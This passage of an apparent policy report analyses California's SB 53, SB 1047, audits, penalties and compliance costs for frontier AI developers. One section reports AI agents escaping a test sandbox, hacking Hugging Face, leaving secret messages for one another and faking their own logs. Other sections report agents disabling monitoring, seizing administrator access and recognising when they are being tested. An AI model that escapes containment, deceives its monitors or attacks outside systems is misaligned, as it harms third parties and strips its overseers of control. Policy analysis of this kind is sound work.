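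The public sees only a summary of a large developer's risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some outside testers get more access, usually under private contracts, but the developer can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. A statement that outside experts tested a model might therefore mean that they spent two months with access to its inner workings, or that they spent a weekend using only its chat window.

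Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helped a tester design a virus would itself be dangerous. SB 1047 addressed this by letting the state see such details privately. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, a developer had to keep the unredacted report of its yearly audit until five years after the model was withdrawn, and show it to the Attorney General on request. SB 53 requires no audit, so the Attorney General has no such report to request. The Attorney General can still demand documents in an investigation, but must first suspect wrongdoing.

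### What a good test result proves

A harder problem is that even complete test records would not show what a model cannot do. If testers fail to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, they may have used poor prompts or lacked a tool that a criminal would add.

There is also a statistical limit. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with probability p each time someone asks, and testers ask n times without getting any. The highest value of p that they can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

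(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testers try 1,000 times to get a dangerous answer from a model and fail every time, the model could still answer dangerously 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million similar requests. Testers would need about three million attempts without a dangerous answer to show that the rate was below one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only for requests like the ones they tried, and attackers look for requests that nobody has tried.

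The calculation also depends on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore run every test it promised, report the results honestly, and still miss a dangerous ability.

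Tests are better at showing that a release would be dangerous than at showing that it would be safe. One successful attack proves that a model can attack, but even a thousand refusals don't rule it out.

Audit findings also go out of date. Companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, conclude that human checkers will never keep up. They propose an automatic "Inspector" that would continuously compare an AI system with the law, and a "Mechanic" that would repair any fault. But the Inspector needs true information about the system, and they acknowledge that verifying information from an untrusted source without direct access is still an open problem.

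All this weakens a law that forbids unsafe releases more than one that makes companies keep their promises. If a framework commits a company to two weeks of outside testing before release, an inspector with access to the records can check whether the testing took place without having to settle what the tests proved. This makes SB 53 easier to enforce than SB 1047.

### Who would notice a breach?

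The state depends on developers to report their own critical safety incidents, and SB 53's definition of an incident leaves them room not to. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan makes this complaint in the summary of her new bill, AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). She says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year had to be reported, including the attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

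A company may also not know that an incident has happened. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has fewer incidents to report.

Employees can report a breach, and outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, as critics of OpenAI have done. But there may be no public evidence when a company breaks a promise about internal testing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law "only in fairly egregious cases".

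The agencies that receive the reports were not set up to supervise AI companies. California's Office of Emergency Services is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, has other responsibilities that include consumer fraud and pollution. The office must leave trade secrets and security details out of its yearly report. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

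California has started to hire specialists. Michael Chen, who helped write Singer and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the project, went to OpenAI. The state is competing with the companies it supervises for a small group of experts, and the companies can pay far more.

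New York's arrangement looks better on paper, because developers pay for its new office and the office is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois relies on its Attorney General and emergency management agency, but its required audits will bring in outside expertise from 2028.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a specialist regulator. The Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them work on research, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act. The American laws passed so far give no state agency the office's power to have a model withdrawn from the market.

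### What a breach costs

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is always less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, more than fifteen times that share, and the gap widens as a company grows.

| Yearly revenue | SB 53, one violation | New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | EU maximum |
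|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% |

If a company cared only about money, it would break the law whenever

G > q × F

where G is what it gains, q is the chance that the state catches and punishes it, and F is the penalty. Suppose that skipping a round of tests brings in $5 million through an earlier release, and the company has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $25 million to deter it. Under SB 53 the expected penalty for one violation is at most $200,000. At the rate Epoch AI found Anthropic spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million lasts about 13 minutes.

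This slightly overstates the law's weakness. The cap applies to each violation, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for several models might owe several million dollars. The European percentages are also maximums. A court ruling that a company broke its safety promises could also lose it customers and help anyone who later sued it. These effects probably matter more than SB 53's fine, but mainly for companies with a reputation for safety.

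SB 1047's penalties grew with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If that cost was $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's cap. But the version of the bill that passed would have let the state collect that money only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

### How SB 1047 lost its regulator

Earlier versions of SB 1047 had much stricter enforcement. They would have created a state body called the Frontier Model Division to receive developers' yearly certificates of compliance, write guidance, and charge fees to pay for its work. The Attorney General could have sued for penalties before anyone was hurt. In August 2024 legislators dropped the planned division, gave some of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, and limited the penalties. The bill still required yearly outside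 audits when the governor vetoed it.

Critics called the earlier design overreach because it imposed heavy penalties while the science was unsettled. A developer and an official could have disagreed in good faith about how much testing was enough, and the developer could have owed millions for a harmless release. The division's guidance might also have become binding in practice, since few companies would have risked ignoring it. Anthropic preferred to hold developers liable after a disaster.

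Supporters of the original design saw the cuts as a serious loss. Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a start-up worth $2 billion causes a disaster that costs $50 billion, it can pay only a small part of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. No payment makes up for mass deaths either. The state could still have asked a court to stop a violation before it caused harm, but without a specialist division it would have had fewer people able to recognise a violation.

 

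The limit on penalties addressed a fair complaint. Abolishing the division mainly deprived the state of two years in which its staff could have been learning the subject. In September 2026 Newsom asked the same Government Operations Agency for advice on overseeing frontier developers. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) pointed out that some of the measures he asked about, including outside evaluation and an emergency "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed.

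### Outside auditors

Audits are the main reply to the objection that governments can't check compliance. An auditor can read confidential records, interview staff and run its own tests, and the state doesn't have to employ all the experts itself.

California came close to requiring audits in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for third-party audits to SB 53 that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but the final law left it out. A year later, the committee's analysis of another bill, *SB 813* (2026), noted that California still had no such requirement.

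The analysis also describes how Anthropic's position on outside testing changed. In March 2024 the company expected the law to require such testing eventually, but thought it was not yet clear which standards would work. By June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted regulators to treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and the power to block a release. Under the company's proposal, evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish their view of whether the developer had judged the risks correctly.

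Illinois is the only state that has made audits compulsory. California took a more cautious step in September 2026 with two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up certification for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Lost Coast Outpost noted that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria.

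One objection is that too few people can check compliance. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California is already struggling with conflicts of interest and with the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. Older software audits were narrower. In the 1980s, for example, an audit of American Airlines' booking system found that it put the airline's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. Auditors of a frontier model have no single list of results to inspect.

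Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they want leading developers to reach soon, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An audit today is therefore more likely to catch carelessness than deliberate deception. If a law forced every developer to find an auditor at once, the audits might be superficial.

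Auditors may also be lenient towards the companies that pay them. Illinois's rules on fees and financial ties help, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies.

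An auditor needs a standard to measure the company against, as well as independence. ARI points out that SB 53 would let a developer declare that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. The developer could then pass an independent audit by doing only what it had declared.

### Evaluators chosen by the state

In November 2026, Newsom's advisers addressed this gap by recommending that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also wanted the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

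AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would put much of this into law. Mowshowitz sums it up as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not pick a lenient one. They would work inside the company continuously and could notice changes that a yearly audit would miss. Developers would have to assess a model before using it internally, report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, and warn an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would apply its strictest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, replacing SB 53's revenue test.

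These evaluators would work beside a company's staff every day, and might come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. The Office of Emergency Services would then need to act on what they found. A mistaken order to suspend a model could cut off a service that hospitals and businesses relied on, while a late order could be useless. Officials would have to decide within hours, based on tests that can't prove a model safe.

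Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If AB 1 took effect as soon as it passed, California might have to place evaluators inside the leading laboratories before publishing its criteria for certifying the evaluators.

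## How did California's law fare in its first serious cases?

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In September 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, and in November, California's Attorney General sued the company. No court has ruled on OpenAI's conduct, so the public record consists mostly of the company's account and other people's accusations.

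### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its newest models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an environment with no open route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

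Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response.

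Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event has to meet only one of them.

The clause on model weights applies only when unauthorised access to them, or changing or copying them, results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the clause doesn't apply, whatever happened to any weights.

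The clause on catastrophic risk covers harm that results when such a risk materialises. The attack involved two kinds of event that can qualify, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. But it fell far short of the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Stolen or damaged data might count as damage, because property includes intangible property, but nothing reported suggests a loss on that scale. The state could have read the clause to cover any harm, however small, if $1 billion of damage had been foreseeable, but it evidently did not.

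The clause on loss of control describes the attack almost exactly, but it too requires death or bodily injury.

The clause on deception is the closest call, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and agents that fake their own logs seem to do that. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The company could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around controls, but the test invited the model to attack a practice target, not to fool the people running it.

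The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company would seem to be about as strong a demonstration as possible without an actual catastrophe. But breaking into one company's servers is far from causing $1 billion in damage, and the attack may only have revealed an existing risk. Mission Local does not report which condition Snow thought was missing, so his conclusion gives other companies little guidance.

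Critics of vague safety laws had feared that a careful developer might be punished for guessing wrong about what they required. In this case, the clear phrase "death or bodily injury" settled two of the four clauses, and the vague wording helped the developer.

The legislature had considered a wider definition of a reportable incident. The July 2025 draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and it covered deception even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that draft, but the legislature narrowed both clauses before it passed the bill.

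A report might not have changed much in this case. OpenAI disclosed the incident sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required, and reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. A duty to report would have mattered more for incidents that nobody announced. Reuters was the first to report, months later, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover that attack either.

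### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A critical failure of technical controls could also count, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The attack fits both descriptions, and neither requires an injury or deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably raise the risk of a $500 million disaster, but this would have been a harder case to make than under SB 53, and OpenAI would have had only 72 hours to decide whether to report.

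It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its risk assessment and its ban on unreasonable risk applied before a developer released a model or put it to use, but not while the developer was using the model only for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so the company and the state would have argued over whether an evaluation run with the filters off in a sandbox that leaked was reasonable.

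SB 1047's duties that began before training would have applied, including the duty to be able to shut a model down. But a developer can use that ability only once it knows something is wrong, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. An outside auditor might have spotted the weak monitoring. But the bill's audits would not have started until 2026, so OpenAI's first audit might not have been finished by July.

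Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, more cautiously told Mission Local that California "could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits". A former OpenAI employee thought the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two of its opponents in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna blamed reinforcement learning for the incident and wanted a federal institute to regulate it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

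### The missing risk tiers

The second case tested a different part of SB 53, a developer's duty to follow its own framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirement. The company said it would assess every new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, with specific safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

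OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations under the older framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level.

That defence is reasonable for cyber risk, where readers can find the result under another name, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

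The missing tiers could mean that OpenAI broke the law in one of two ways. If OpenAI never assigned them, it appears not to have followed its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, its transparency reports may fall short, because a large developer must use those reports to summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results. SB 53 lets a developer redact sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its Preparedness evaluations are the required assessments and that the tiers are only labels. To decide, a court would have to compare the two frameworks closely.

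The accusation is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI promised a tier for it, but SB 53 does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the state might have no power to enforce that promise. The four risks in OpenAI's document are the same ones the EU's Code of Practice names, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with both California and the EU in mind.

The Midas Project had made an earlier accusation in February, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that it concerned special safeguards, which OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The September accusation is much easier to check, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card, while outsiders can't easily see which safeguards a company has used inside its own systems.

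This case also bears on the attack because a version of GPT-5.6 took part in it. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI should have published that model's tier for loss of control in June. Nobody can know whether an assessment would have exposed the weak sandbox, but OpenAI had promised to assess the danger it failed to prevent a few weeks later.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws instead of SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that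 endangers or obstructs a whole community.

Bonta does not mention SB 53 in its opening paragraphs either, but its caption leaves room for a claim based on that law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would come close to an SB 53 violation if those policies included OpenAI's published framework. The legislature expected the laws to overlap, and wrote in SB 53 that its duties add to those under existing law and do not limit existing remedies.

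Bonta can also seek more remedies under the general laws than under SB 53's main chapter, which provides only for fines. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The second is that the testing itself endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had removed the safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and put them in a flawed environment.

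These are allegations, and so is Bonta's account of the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

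An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asks for.

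Bonta repeated the charges in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court had not ruled by then.

Advocacy groups have sued more of the industry by the same route. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite incidents such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows private suits, but plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult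 for groups whose main concern is future disasters.

### Who can warn the state?

Staff might tell investigators what happened if their company won't. SB 53 protects some staff, but critics argue that late amendments left out too many of the people who could give a warning.

The July 2025 draft protected contractors as well as employees. It also restricted contracts that would stop outside organisations from telling the Attorney General what they learned while assessing a developer's catastrophic risks. The legislature then removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final debate. The enacted law protects a "covered employee", an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

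An engineer who trains models and sees agents leave a sandbox may therefore fall outside SB 53's protection. An older section of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for staff who are not covered employees. Those staff could still lack protection if they report conduct that is dangerous but legal. OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face attack, so an engineer who told the state about it would have needed to cite another law the company had broken.

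The deletion of the provision covering outside organisations also matters, because METR and Redwood Research learned more about the attack than the state did, under terms that OpenAI had negotiated. The provision might have protected them if they had wanted to tell the Attorney General something that their agreement with OpenAI kept confidential, though it would not have let them investigate further.

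SB 53 gives the employees it does cover fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

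The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the same provisions for a different reason. They wrote that a "specific and substantial danger" was an "inherently subjective" test, and that the law should protect only reports of something illegal. The phrase is vague, but employees bear most of the risk of that vagueness, because someone who misjudges the danger can lose their job. The law reduces this risk by requiring only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Protecting only reports of illegal acts would be clearer, but it would have given less protection to anyone who warned the state about the escaped agents.

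### A narrow law, general law or promises that outsiders can check

There is a strong case that SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly. The legislature listed loss of control among the catastrophic risks, yet hundreds of agents could escape and attack another company without triggering a report. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, but the definition could be wider without covering every incident. If Bonta's figure is right, even a rule covering every loss of control in testing would have produced only dozens of reports from OpenAI.

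In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed covering conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The table compares how that proposal and the other definitions apply to the attack and two other events. In one, Bonta alleges, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. In the other, which OpenAI disclosed in October, agents it used internally had been able to disable its monitoring.

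| Would the developer have to report it? | Attack on Hugging Face | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own systems | Agents disable OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | No, according to the state | Only if they used deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if they used deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably | If they used deception or damaged property | If they used deception |
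| SB 1047 | Probably | If it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | If it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's proposal would cover an attack that its victim had already announced, but not the two events inside the company, which outsiders are much less likely to notice. OpenAI also wanted stronger rules on internal security, which might make such events rarer but would not require anyone to report them to the state.

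The monitoring case is a better test of SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were doing ordinary work rather than being evaluated. The public cannot know whether OpenAI reported the monitoring case, since the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due before January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

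Bonta's lawsuit gives some support to those who thought general law was enough. The state did not need a special AI statute to demand documents, and may not need one to win an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. But Bonta could sue only after an attack, and he began investigating after the victim had detected it and OpenAI had disclosed it. The suit should also worry anyone who opposed SB 1047 because it was vague. "Unfair" business practices and "public nuisance" are at least as vague as "reasonable care", and neither standard specifies what a careful AI developer should do. Pusateri complained that the state had singled out OpenAI, and companies will make the same complaint whenever officials apply a general standard to one of them first.

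The missing risk tiers are the best evidence in favor of disclosure. Because OpenAI had published a promise of its own choosing, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, could compare it with three system cards. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public also depends on what the company had said about its testing. Disclosure did not prevent the attack, however, and the Midas Project cannot make OpenAI publish the tiers.

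Disclosure can also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI could avoid another dispute over tiers by removing them from its framework. If Bonta wins because OpenAI described its sandbox too confidently, other developers could protect themselves by building better sandboxes, but describing their existing ones more vaguely would cost less.

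## What does compliance cost, and who bears it?

Critics of frontier AI laws often call compliance expensive, but few of them give a figure, and the figures that exist measure different things. A law can cost a developer money in at least five ways. Staff spend time writing frameworks and reports. Tests and audits need outside experts. The company may delay a release while it finishes its assessments. Lawyers have to manage the risk of penalties and lawsuits, and the company may decide a model isn't worth building.

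Staff time and audit fees are the easiest costs to measure because companies record them in timesheets and invoices, but someone still has to separate the work a law causes from the work a company would have done anyway. Delays are harder to measure because that requires knowing when the model would otherwise have come out, and nobody can count the models that companies never built. Legal risk depends on how often the state sues, and California's one suit against OpenAI relies on laws more general than SB 53.

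The costs that are hardest to measure, such as sales lost to a delayed release, could also be the largest. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $19 million in sales, before counting customers who leave for a rival. An estimate that covers only paperwork and testing could therefore miss most of the cost of a law that delays releases. Delay is less of a concern under SB 53, California's current law, which sets no waiting period, than under SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act, which both banned unreasonably risky releases.

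### Published estimates and their gaps

California's official figures leave out what companies would spend to comply and cover only the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that an earlier draft of SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year thereafter, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department supplied those figures when it asked for the money, so it had little reason to keep them low. Legislators then moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which the California Legislature (2025) expected to need perhaps a few million dollars a year.

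California's taxpayers pay for that work, while New York's law divides the running costs of its new regulatory office among the developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill contained such a charge. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would owe $500,000.

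There is no sound estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost developers. A complete estimate would also have to include costs to auditors and to companies that rent out computing power, since the bill placed duties on them too, as CSIS notes.

The most detailed cost estimate for any of these measures is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted strict European rules for general-purpose models and used its results to argue for them. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimates the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that was tougher on these models than the other proposals then under negotiation, so its figures do not describe the final Act.

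The Future Society assumed that a developer training a model with 10^24 operations would need five extra staff for three months, which came to €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. It added about €101,000 for outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen the internal tests by a third. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total is about €1.4 million (roughly $1.5 million), or 0.07% of the €2 billion it expected such a model to require. At 10^24 operations, the share is 1.34%.

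Those percentages understate the burden, because the €2 billion includes the full price of chips that a developer can also use to train other models. For a developer that spent $100 million on rented computing for one model, $1.5 million would be 1.5% of that spending, which is about twenty times the published share but still small.

The Future Society assumed that nine out of ten models at the largest size would fail their first outside evaluation. It budgeted for a second evaluation but, strangely, not for the work of making the model pass or for the sales lost in the meantime. If the assumed failure rate is roughly right, those two costs could easily exceed everything it counted.

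Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also expected compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, but did not calculate the figure. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who supports such regulation, reasoned that only a few rich companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Companies now release models more often than that, with OpenAI alone releasing three within four months of 2026. But even at ten models a year, compliance at $1.5 million per model would cost $15 million, which the largest developers can afford.

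*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the RAISE Act. Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. That is equivalent to about one full-time employee, which is a surprisingly low figure for a critic of the bill to publish.

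It is hard to know how reliable these estimates are. Chatbots have no experience running a compliance department, and estimates from several chatbots trained on much the same text are not independent. Rinehart treated the wide range as evidence that the law's costs were unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at estimating them. The bill he gave them also required regular outside audits, a requirement New York later dropped.

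Rinehart had tried the method before on a federal proposal that resembles SB 53's quarterly summaries. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every three months. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this into 333 hours per company and compared that figure with the chatbots' answers of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concluded that officials probably underestimate costs, although one answer was below the official figure and another was close to it.

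Three business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, which does not train frontier models, suggested a yearly cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Official estimates of paperwork do deserve suspicion. Rinehart cites a US Government Accountability Office review that found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and that another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

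Illinois's audits may be the most expensive paperwork requirement in any of the American laws, and there is no sound estimate of their cost either. If six auditors each worked 60 days at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, the fee would be $1.08 million. That excludes the time the developer's staff would spend answering the auditors' questions and finding records.

Several larger figures cited in this debate concern other rules. Marino and Lane cite estimates that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17%, or up to €400,000, to the cost of an AI system. Neither estimate covers the duties on frontier models, and the 17% figure dates from 2021, before the EU added rules for general-purpose models to the draft. A German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year is for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, which reports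 the German figure, found no estimate of compliance costs in the Code of Practice for frontier models, only a statement that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". California's estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for risk assessments are for a privacy law that covers more than 52,000 businesses. SB 53's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

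### Work that developers already do

These estimates depend on how much of the work is new. If a company already tests its models and publishes the results, a law requiring this adds very little work. Anthropic made this point when it endorsed SB 53, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. The New York State Senate included a finding in the amended RAISE Act that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice.

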